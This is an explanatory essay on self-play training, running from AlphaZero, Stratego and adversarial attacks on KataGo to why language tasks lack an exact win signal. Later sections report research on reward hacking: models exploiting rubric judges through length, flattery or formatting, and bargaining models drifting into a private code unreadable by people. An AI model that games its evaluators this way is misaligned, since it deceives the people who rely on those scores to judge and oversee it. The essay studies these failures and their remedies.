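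At the same rate, replacing 20,000 simulations per move in Go would take about 4,500 times as much training. Nobody has shown that the rate applies to Go, or that a network of AlphaGo Zero's size could store so much. Still, the estimate may help explain why the network alone was so much weaker than the full program after 40 days of training.

### What happens when training uses less search

AlphaGo Zero's two ratings measure what search adds during play, but not how strong the network would have become if it had trained without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how search affects training on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, using MuZero, which searches with a learned substitute for the rules.

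Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with Q-learning, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. In Q-learning, a network predicts the future score for each action and corrects its predictions using the rewards that follow and its own later predictions. The version without search matched the best earlier Q-learning program, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. The researchers suspect that search provides more accurate training targets. The experiment covers only one game and compares search with only one alternative.

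MuZero's developers also trained versions of it on Ms. Pacman with different numbers of simulations per move, then tested them all with 50. Six simulations per move were enough for effective learning, even though the search couldn't try each of the game's eight possible actions. Versions trained with more simulations learned faster and scored higher.

Very small searches can also make a policy worse. In the earlier example, the first two simulations both went to move A. If the search had stopped there, its visit counts would have given A a probability of 100%. Training would then have pushed the network toward A, even though the second simulation had found a strong reply to it.

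Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) propose a remedy in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*. Their search samples several moves at random without repeats, then shifts probability toward those with higher values. With two simulations, it might try moves A and B once each, get values of +0.1 and +0.4, and favor B. Their versions of AlphaZero and MuZero matched the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari games, and did significantly better than the originals when searches used few simulations. AlphaZero therefore needed so many simulations in training partly because of how its search chose and counted moves.

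Search can also get more out of games a program has already played. MuZero Reanalyze repeatedly searches old positions with its latest network and trains on the improved results. After 200 million frames per Atari game, its median score was 731% of a human tester's, compared with 431% for the best earlier program with the same amount of experience. The two programs differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from searching again.

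After training, how much search helps depends on the game. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its thinking time increased from the 0.1 seconds used in training to 10 seconds. In the Atari games, the average score rose only slightly with more search and stopped improving at around 100 simulations. MuZero played them well even with a single simulation, which means following the network's policy directly. Schrittwieser and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had already learned most of the benefit of search. Inaccuracies in MuZero's learned model may also have limited what longer searches could add.

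### Strong play without search

A network can store enough of a search's output to play chess well without searching. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on positions from 10 million games between people. The chess engine Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, and the network learned to predict these estimates. It then played the move with the highest prediction. Against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games, though it remained weaker than Stockfish. Neumann and Gros note that the network solved chess puzzles better when training weighted all positions equally than when it weighted them by their frequency in human games.

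Stockfish evaluated the positions, which came from people. It gets its estimates from search and from an evaluation network, which its developers had trained partly on data from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by self-play, as AlphaZero did. Much of the transformer's knowledge therefore originally came from computation based on the rules. The experiment shows that a network can store much of what search has found, but not that the network could have found it without search.

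Self-play can also reach a high level without search in either training or play. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents DeepNash, a DeepMind program that reached the level of human experts in Stratego this way. Its developers considered search impractical because each player's hidden pieces could be arranged in so many ways.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a real-time strategy game in which players also lack full information. The program learned by a policy-gradient method, which makes moves more likely if they led to better results than expected, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

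These programs use the results of many games to improve their policies, while AlphaZero also calculates better moves within each game. Search is also possible when some information is hidden. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) used a new form of it in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players can't see the whole board.

### Stratego for a few thousand dollars

Ataraxos, which beat the Stratego champion Pim Niemeijer, trains through self-play without search, then uses search during matches. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) why AlphaZero's method doesn't carry over directly. A Go position has a correct value whatever happened before, but the value of a Stratego move depends on which pieces the opponent is likely to be hiding, and that depends on how the opponent chooses moves. If a player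 attacks only with strong pieces, every attack reveals that the attacking piece is strong, so good players bluff and must do so at the right frequency.

Self-play can cycle through strategies under these conditions, because each change in how often one side bluffs changes the other side's best response. Sokota and colleagues dampened this cycling with a penalty that pulled Ataraxos toward random play. They gradually reduced both the penalty and the size of the updates. During self-play, Ataraxos chose its moves directly from its network.

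After self-play, the researchers trained a second network to predict the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. During a match, Ataraxos uses this network to sample possible arrangements. It plays out each candidate move on these arrangements for up to 40 turns, using its own policy for both sides, and averages the values of the resulting positions. It then updates its policy once more, as in training but only for the current position. This takes about 1.3 seconds per move.

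| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 2,095 |
| With search | 2,218 |
| With search, but guessing hidden pieces as if the opponent played at random | 2,148 |
| With search, but without the penalty for departing from the network's policy | 1,733 |

Search adds 123 points to Ataraxos's rating, which corresponds to an expected score of 67% against the network alone. This gain isn't directly comparable to rating gains in Go, because the randomness of good Stratego play narrows the rating differences between players. Even so, most of Ataraxos's strength came from its network. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side, the network alone won 50-game series against three of the world's top four players.

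Replacing the second network's predictions with much cruder guesses lowered the program's rating by about 70 points, and the error margins of the two ratings overlap. These results don't support Slashdot's description of that network as the program's key advantage. The last row of the table also shows that search can make the program play worse. The search used the program's own network to simulate the opponent. Without the penalty, it exploited that network's peculiarities and chose moves that worked poorly against other players.

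| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for training | 1,024 TPU nodes, two to three months | 16 H100 graphics processors for a week, then four for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Games of self-play | about 5.5 billion | about 163 million |

Sokota and colleagues estimate that Ataraxos's self-play run cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's. Since Ataraxos played about 1/34 as many games, each game cost about 1/15 as much. Games cost less because of newer hardware, a fast simulator that runs on graphics processors, and changes to the training. For example, training only on moves that had turned out much better or worse than expected made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and reduced the number of games the program needed.

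The cost figures are approximate. DeepNash's relies partly on a researcher's memory of how long training took, and Ataraxos's covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. The two programs have never played each other, because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer works, but Ataraxos has a clearly better record against people. DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 at the 2023 world championship, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Niemeijer. Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games at the 2025 championship.

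Better algorithms can therefore greatly reduce the computing that self-play needs, so the size of DeepMind's early runs isn't a reliable guide to the minimum. But Ataraxos still needed 163 million games, far more than any person could play. Sokota and colleagues say that more computing during play wouldn't keep making it stronger, because its search imitates only a single training update. They expect that it would need a better search algorithm to keep improving with more search time.

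## When does self-play fail even though the rules are known?

A rating measures how well a program does against particular opponents, so it may not reveal mistakes that none of those opponents exploit. In small games, researchers can look for such mistakes by comparing the program's moves with those of an exact solver, which computes the best moves in any position. Some programs trained with AlphaZero's method pass this test, including Jones's models on small Hex boards, but not all do.

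### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong, Ram and Yu trained AlphaZero on two games for which they had exact solvers (*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, 2026). One was Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to line up four wins. The first player can force a win, but only by starting in the middle column. The trained programs played 60 games against themselves and chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time. Every game contained a mistake, and the earliest came within the first two moves on average. In one listed game, the program opened in the second column from the right, which let the second player force a win.

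The 78.5% is a strict measure because the solver ranks quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones, so some mismatches don't affect who wins. In the same game, the first player's second move counts as a mistake even though the position was already lost.

Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. A player picks a square and removes it, along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. The first player can always win on a board with more than one square. To see why, suppose that removing only the bottom-right square were a losing first move. The second player would then have a winning reply, but that reply would remove the bottom-right square anyway, so the first player could have opened with it. This proves that a winning first move exists but doesn't identify it.

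On a square board, the first player can win with a simple strategy of taking the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves from the row to the column or the reverse. AlphaZero did this in the games listed for 9×9 and 10×10 boards. On 9×10 and 10×11 boards, where the same opening would leave a row and column of unequal length, it missed the winning first move in all 120 games.

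Kong and colleagues then used the solver as a teacher. They added a third term to the loss, next to those for the policy and the value:

−λ · Σ q(a) · log p(a)

Here *p* is the network's policy, *q* is a distribution that splits nearly all its probability among the solver's best moves, and λ is the term's weight. Self-play and search stayed the same.

| | Connect Four | Chomp, 9×10 | Chomp, 10×11 |
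|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves chosen, AlphaZero | 78.5% | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| Best moves chosen, with solver labels | 84.9% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Games without a mistake, AlphaZero | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Games without a mistake, with solver labels | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Correct in random positions, AlphaZero | 33 of 56 | 17 of 34 | 14 of 35 |
| Correct in random positions, with solver labels | 43 of 56 | 34 of 34 | 29 of 35 |

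The labels helped most in Chomp. On the 10×11 board, the program with labels played 60 games without a mistake but still chose the wrong move in six of 35 random positions. Its labels covered only positions from its own games, and once it played correctly, those games no longer reached many other positions.

These were small training runs, with 7,000 games for each Chomp board and 14,000 for Connect Four, compared with 44 million for AlphaZero's chess run. Kong and colleagues also didn't vary the amount of search. The results therefore show that AlphaZero learned these games slowly and that better labels sped it up, but they don't show that longer training would have failed.

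The win signal was one source of error. In the Connect Four games, the player to move was losing in 814 positions according to the solver, but still won from 117 of them because the opponent made mistakes. AlphaZero's training would label all 117 as wins. The solver's labels did not reduce this problem because they corrected only the policy.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) avoids such labels by training the network with one-move backward induction, using the network's own estimates as the values of the next positions. In Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, this produced more accurate values than AlphaZero's, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move. Looking only one move ahead, the simpler program played slightly worse than AlphaZero in Connect Four and clearly better in Hex. It lost to a search-based program in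 9×9 Go, but that program improved when it used the simpler program's value estimates. So some of AlphaZero's errors come from its training targets, and a different kind of self-play can reduce them.

### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

No exact solver exists for full-size Go, but researchers can train a program to look for mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained an attacker against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the attacker improved. The attacker learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it trained only on its own moves and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

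The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the attacker still had stones inside KataGo's territory. Tromp–Taylor scoring treats those stones as alive, so KataGo lost the points. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker, which found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

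The second attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to beat any human. When KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the method from its games and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server. The method worked even when KataGo received a nine-stone head start.

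KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from ring positions. The improved program defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against this defense and two others. For the second defense, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from how convolutional layers combine information from neighboring points.

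| Defense | Defender's simulations per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these attackers captured rings, but the defenses made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a post about the same research, the attacker in the first row won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. Another attacker, trained separately against the nine-round defender, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.

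In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a larger improvement from mixing convolutional and transformer layers. In games that started with a ring already on the board, the original attacker beat their convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24%. They did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, the test that the other defenses had failed. Both networks had also learned from human games, so the convolutional network's losses show that training on such games can leave the same weakness.

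### Positions that self-play seldom reaches

Since changing the network's design didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause. According to a comment by KataGo's developer on *Beyond the Board*, self-play explores ordinary fights between groups of stones well, but rings are rare, and what the network learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over to rings.

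The mistake can last partly because training lowers the average error over the positions in the program's own games. If one position in a million contains a ring, and the network values it at +1 when the right value is −1, the squared error of 4 adds only 0.000004 to the average. But an attacker can create such a position in almost every game.

Self-play also tends to keep these positions rare, because both players use the same network. If the network wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, the player who could capture it avoids positions where one forms. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives an example from chess, in which ordinary search avoided a position that the network misjudged, so training never corrected the mistake. The paper's modified search seeks out such positions.

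Another remedy is to start some games from different positions. KataGo starts some after a few random moves or from altered positions of earlier games, and the Go-Exploit method starts some from stored positions, as *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes. This helps only if the new starting positions include the ones that matter. Rings differ in size, in the space inside them and in the stones around them, and KataGo's developer points out that the number of combinations is enormous.

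A network can train under an exact rule and still not learn when the rule matters. Most versions of Go have a superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position. One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers, which didn't use rings, got KataGo to give up two stones that it could recapture only by breaking this rule. KataGo had trained with the rule, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids. But the developer found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that the rule matters so rarely that the network learned to ignore it for this pattern of stones.

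### Going in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, self-play can fail even if the program learns perfectly from every game. Suppose the first version always plays rock, and each new version learns the best reply to the previous one. The second version plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats the one before it every time, but the fourth is identical to the first.

One way out is to reply to the whole record of past moves. If the record contains R rocks, P papers and S scissors, and a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the total scores against it are

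rock: S − P, paper: R − S, scissors: P − R.

Suppose the record starts with a single rock and the program repeatedly adds the best reply to the record, keeping its previous move when two replies are equally good. Paper is best until the record contains three papers. Scissors is then best until there are six scissors, and rock until there are ten rocks. The program keeps cycling through the three moves, but its runs grow slowly compared with the record, so each move's share of the record evens out.

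| Moves in the record | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best reply's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 46 | 22% | 33% | 46% | 0.13 |
| 1,306 | 31% | 33% | 36% | 0.02 |

The shares approach one third each, a mixture that no opponent can beat on average. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Only the average becomes safe, because the latest version still plays the same move many times in a row. A program therefore has to save the average or choose at random among its past versions.

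In Go and chess, players take turns and see the whole board, so the correct value of a position doesn't depend on the opponent's habits, and the best move doesn't need to be random. Once a program evaluates the end of the game correctly, that evaluation stays correct even if the opponent changes strategy.

Imperfect players of these games can still beat each other in a circle. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. A perfect Go player could not be part of such a circle, because no opponent could do better against it than perfect play allows. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, any player who always makes the same move loses to a player who always makes another.

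In games where players move at the same time or hide information, a population of opponents can keep older strategies in play. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) describes a method called double oracle, which builds up a list of moves. In rock-paper-scissors, the list might begin with only rock. The best reply is paper, so paper is added. With only rock and paper available, both players should choose paper, and the best reply to that is scissors. After scissors is added, the equilibrium is to play each move one third of the time. No reply does better, so the method stops. Rock stays on the list when paper is added, so the program cannot lose its ability to deal with rock.

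In larger games, the list can consist of whole trained programs. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, trained against a league of current and past versions of itself, some of which trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others. Such a population protects only against strategies similar to those it contains. After the nine rounds of attack and defense in Go, the final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds but remained vulnerable to new ones. Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing to train the attackers as to train the defenders, so the computing needed to find new strategies limited how many the defender could learn from.

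### Games that need shared conventions

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers. Everyone moves at the same time, and a player can order a unit to support another player's unit. In the version without messages, players can signal their intentions only through their moves. The final scores add up to a fixed total, but two players can both gain by cooperating against the rest.

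Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program named DORA to play this version from scratch. They also trained it on a two-player version with the same map and rules, where it became superhuman. With seven players, the results depended on which programs filled the other seats. A program trained on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA also did poorly against six programs trained on human games.

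DORA had apparently learned a way of playing that works among players who share it, while the other programs had learned a different one from human games. In two-player zero-sum games this would not matter. Any equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent, so a player can learn one on its own. With more players, there is no such guarantee, because the best move can depend on which equilibrium the others follow.

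Starting from human games isn't enough to fix this, since later self-play can still move away from them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore kept human play as an anchor throughout. Their program, Diplodocus, maximizes

expected score − λ · D(π ‖ τ),

where π is the program's policy, τ is a policy that imitates people, and D measures how far π departs from τ. For fixed expected scores Q(a), the best policy is proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

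Suppose people choose move X 90% of the time and move Y 10% of the time. If both moves have the same expected score, the program keeps the human proportions. If Y's expected score is 0.1 higher, a weak anchor with λ = 0.05 raises Y's share to about 45%, while a stronger one with λ = 0.5 raises it only to 12%. The program therefore follows human play when moves score equally, but a large enough advantage can override the anchor. Diplodocus draws λ at random when it predicts other players' moves, to allow for different styles of play. It uses a small λ to choose its own moves.

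Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants with more than two games. AlphaStar's training had also penalized departures from human play, but mainly to help it explore. In Diplomacy, the penalty also kept the program compatible with the people it played with.

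Conventions matter even more when players share a single score. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Suppose a hint about a red card can mean either "play this card" or "keep this card", and partners score 1 if they use the same code and 0 if they don't. Two copies of one program always share a code, so either code gets a perfect score in self-play. But two programs trained separately have only a 50% chance of matching if each settles on a code at random, and with *k* equally good codes the chance is 1/k. More self-play can't help, because games between copies contain no information about which code a stranger uses.

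In earlier experiments cited in the Diplodocus paper, programs trained by self-play from scratch did poorly at Hanabi when paired with people or humanlike partners. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found the same problem in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Programs trained with copies of themselves worked well together but much less well with people. Programs trained with a model of human play were better partners for people.

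Language is a convention too. The Diplodocus paper notes that a program learning from scratch in a cooperative game with free communication would almost certainly not arrive at English. Even a program that starts with English can lose it. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained a model on 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people bargained over books, hats and balls. The model then practiced with a copy of itself and earned points for the value of the items it obtained. When both copies kept learning, their messages diverged from human language. The points depended only on the final deal, so a private code that led to the same deal earned as many points as English. To keep the messages understandable, the researchers held one copy fixed and continued to train the other on some of the human dialogues.

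## Do language tasks have rules and a win signal?

When a language model writes, the next state is the text so far plus one more token, so a program can compute it exactly. In this narrow sense, writing has rules as clear as those of Go. But there is usually no rule that scores the finished text or, in a conversation, determines what the other person will reply.

Suppose a model writes a letter asking a landlord to repair a heater. A program can list every possible next word, but it can't work out from the letter whether the landlord will repair the heater. The bargaining models in *Deal or No Deal?* had a score only because researchers assigned points to the books, hats and balls.

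### Six conditions that Go meets

AlphaZero's training relied on six properties of Go:

- Computable next states: a program can determine the position that follows any move.
- Exact scoring: the rules give every finished game a result.
- Cheap repetition: AlphaZero finished about 170 games of Go a second in its 2017 training run.
- Reachable results: even random play produces wins and losses to learn from.
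- An equal opponent: a copy of the program is always available and exactly as strong.
- Zero-sum stakes: the two players can't both gain by cooperating.

Language tasks meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Task | Computable next states | Exact scoring | Cheap repetition | Reachable results | Equal opponent | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | yes | yes, for the formal statement | yes | only for theorems of suitable difficulty | none | no |
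| Programming with tests | yes | only for the tested cases | usually | depends on the task | none | no |
| Mathematics with known answers | yes | only for the final answer | yes | depends on the problem | none | no |
| Negotiation | with a copy, not with a person | if someone assigns points | with a copy | usually | a copy | partly |
| Essays | yes | no | cheap to write, costly to judge | no exact result to reach | none | no |
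| Personal advice | no | no | no | slow and uncertain | none | no |

Playing an equal opponent also makes success easier to reach. Almost every game of Go has a winner, however weak the two programs are, but a model working alone on a hard theorem may fail every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. This is about 15% when *p* is 1%, but only 0.16% when *p* is 0.01%. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score zero, and the scores don't show which came closest. The model therefore needs problems of the right difficulty, and in much language-model self-play a proposer supplies them.

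Negotiation has an opponent, but the two sides' interests only partly conflict. If one side values books and the other values hats, both can gain from a trade. Because of this, a strategy that works when a model negotiates with a copy of itself may fail with a person, as in Diplomacy and Hanabi.

### Where tests and answer keys fall short

Winning is the whole aim in Go, so the win signal defines success. Tests and answer keys only provide evidence of success.

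Suppose a programmer writes three tests for a function that should return the largest number in a list: [1, 2, 3] should give 3, [4, 9] should give 9, and [7] should give 7. A function that returns the last number passes all three, but it gives 2 for [5, 2]. More tests would catch this mistake, but no practical number can cover every possible list. The tests also don't measure whether another programmer could understand the code.

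*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can reach the right answer in mathematics through flawed reasoning. For example, someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Grading by an answer key gives this the same score as a valid calculation.

A proof checker closes that gap by examining every step, but it doesn't verify that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. If someone accidentally writes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and the checker will correctly accept a worthless proof.

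These gaps act like the systematic scoring errors described earlier, so shortcuts that pass the tests become more common during training. Still, the scores are exact for what they measure, and developers can fix a test once they notice a shortcut. Essays and advice have no such exact score.

### Looking for a score elsewhere

For such tasks, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* gives the example of explaining opportunity cost in economics, where a grader has to judge clarity, accuracy and completeness.

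In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued in *RLHF is just barely RL* that RLHF would not have worked nearly as well for AlphaGo. He imagined collecting 100,000 human judgments of which of two Go positions was better, training a reward model on them, and then training a program to reach positions the model scored highly. People might misjudge who was winning. Worse, the program would soon find positions, unlike any in the comparisons, that happened to score very highly.

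KataGo's weakness with rings of stones makes this second concern more credible, because the weakness arose even though the program trained on real game results. More games could at least correct it, but nothing corrects the errors of a fixed reward model. Karpathy describes language models that start answering many prompts with a repeated "the" because the reward model scores it highly.

Karpathy nevertheless considers RLHF useful, because people can choose the best of several poems more easily than they can write a good one. The method can help a model write better than its raters, but only in ways the raters recognize as better. Reinforcement learning with exact checkers has since become common in mathematics and programming. But Karpathy's hard cases, such as summarizing an article or telling a joke, still have no exact score.

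Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, proposes using many narrow scores instead of one general one. He defines a language game as a set of coded rules for how players exchange text, plus a function that scores each player at the end. Debate and negotiation can take this form. A system that receives no new information from outside can keep improving by playing such games if its feedback stays in line with what an outside observer wants, its experience covers everything the observer cares about, and it has enough computing power.

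Schaul illustrates this with a program that writes proofs and invents lemmas, intermediate results that help prove larger theorems. The program earns a point for each new proof that a checker accepts, while the observer waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture still open when Schaul wrote. He acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem. In other areas, trial and error can correct a program's behavior but not a faulty score.

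Someone would still have to decide which games are worth playing. Schaul argues that this is easier than scoring every sentence, because the designers can see whether a game helped after the program has played it for a while. But choosing games has no win signal either, and Schaul concedes that a program that invents its own games would have no well-defined feedback for inventing them. His position paper reports no experiments, so it also leaves open whether skill at many narrow games would carry over to writing a good essay.

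*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes taking the win signal from the world outside the text. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They distinguish an expert's judgment of an action in advance from a grounded reward, which measures the action's results. An expert who rates a cake recipe is judging in advance, while a person who eats the cake and reports how it tasted provides a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton argue that advance judgment limits what a program can learn, because the program can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. For example, a human rater might well have marked down AlphaGo's move 37 because it was so unlike what people play.

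In their proposal, the user's goal determines which measurements go into the reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the system would adjust this combination according to how satisfied the user is. But each measurement is only a proxy for what the user wants, and many are slow to collect. AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in nine hours. If a million users each reported one result every eight weeks, collecting that many results would take almost seven years.

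A simulation could be faster, and Silver and Sutton suggest training a world model that predicts the effects of advice, including what the user will say next. Such a model would provide an approximate rule for the user's replies, much as MuZero learned a substitute for the rules of Go, although MuZero had the real game to learn from.

Sutton's more recent statements suggest a limit to this approach. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two researchers present their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake". The Chinese news report *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton: AI Should Evolve on Its Own Like a Baby* (Hu, 2026) says that Sutton criticized the idea of world models as low-level physics simulators in a July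 2026 talk. He said a model should be able to answer questions such as whether taking a certain job would make a person happy. He also admitted that researchers can't yet build the system he proposes.

The size of the world matters less for self-play in Go or formal proof, because the board or the proof checker contains everything that determines the result. It is a serious problem for practice conversations with simulated users, because a model could learn to rely on quirks of the simulation, just as DORA learned a way of playing Diplomacy that worked mainly with copies of itself.

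### How learned judges wear out

Until grounded rewards are available for such tasks, developers have to rely on judges that make mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much a language model can be optimized against such a judge before its answers get worse. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model against one of these smaller judges and checked the results with the gold model.

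The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller judge's own score kept rising. The researchers call this over-optimization. It occurred with reinforcement learning and also with a simpler method called best-of-*n*, in which the model writes *n* answers and the judge picks one. To measure the amount of optimization, they used *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the resulting distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score closely follows

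R(d) = d · (α − β · d).

Here α describes the initial improvement and β the growing damage from the judge's errors. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the *d* inside the parentheses, so the curve has a different shape but also rises and falls. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives the following results.

| Answers the judge chooses from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
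|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The judge usually picks a good answer from 150, but it is more likely to pick one that it badly overrates when there are 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

Larger judges and more comparison data improved gold scores, though judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimize more than a smaller one. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance from their starting points.

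Random mistakes alone don't easily explain the decline. Suppose the judge's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. When the judge's score rises, the true score then rises half as much on average, so it never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different form or that other kinds of error are involved. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a term to the judge's score for bias toward features such as length or flattery. Training can raise this term while the true score stays the same or falls.

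Newer judges have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions using rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. A cheap language model checked each answer against the rubric and provided the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another company also graded answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score had dropped more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

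A model can exploit a criterion such as "well-organized" by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. Yang and colleagues therefore left out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. For their largest model, leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, so the method slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

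Better data also helps only up to a point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran the same type of experiment as Gao and colleagues, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They derived a formula that includes the amount of comparison data used to train the smaller judge, and it accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the judge on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but that each round brings a smaller gain. It also reports that judges that reason before scoring do better than others on validation tests, but that this advantage often shrinks or reverses once a model trains against them.

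In most of these experiments, the measure of true quality is a model. A fall in its score shows that two judges' scores have diverged, and the stronger judge could be wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rises, though errors that change during training could. Go still differs because a win meant the same thing throughout AlphaGo Zero's training.

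### Turning a question into a game

A judge might make fewer mistakes if an opponent pointed out the flaws in each answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training models to do this through self-play. Two copies of a model answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy said the most true and useful things, and that copy wins. This turns a question that had no opponent or final result into a zero-sum game between equal players.

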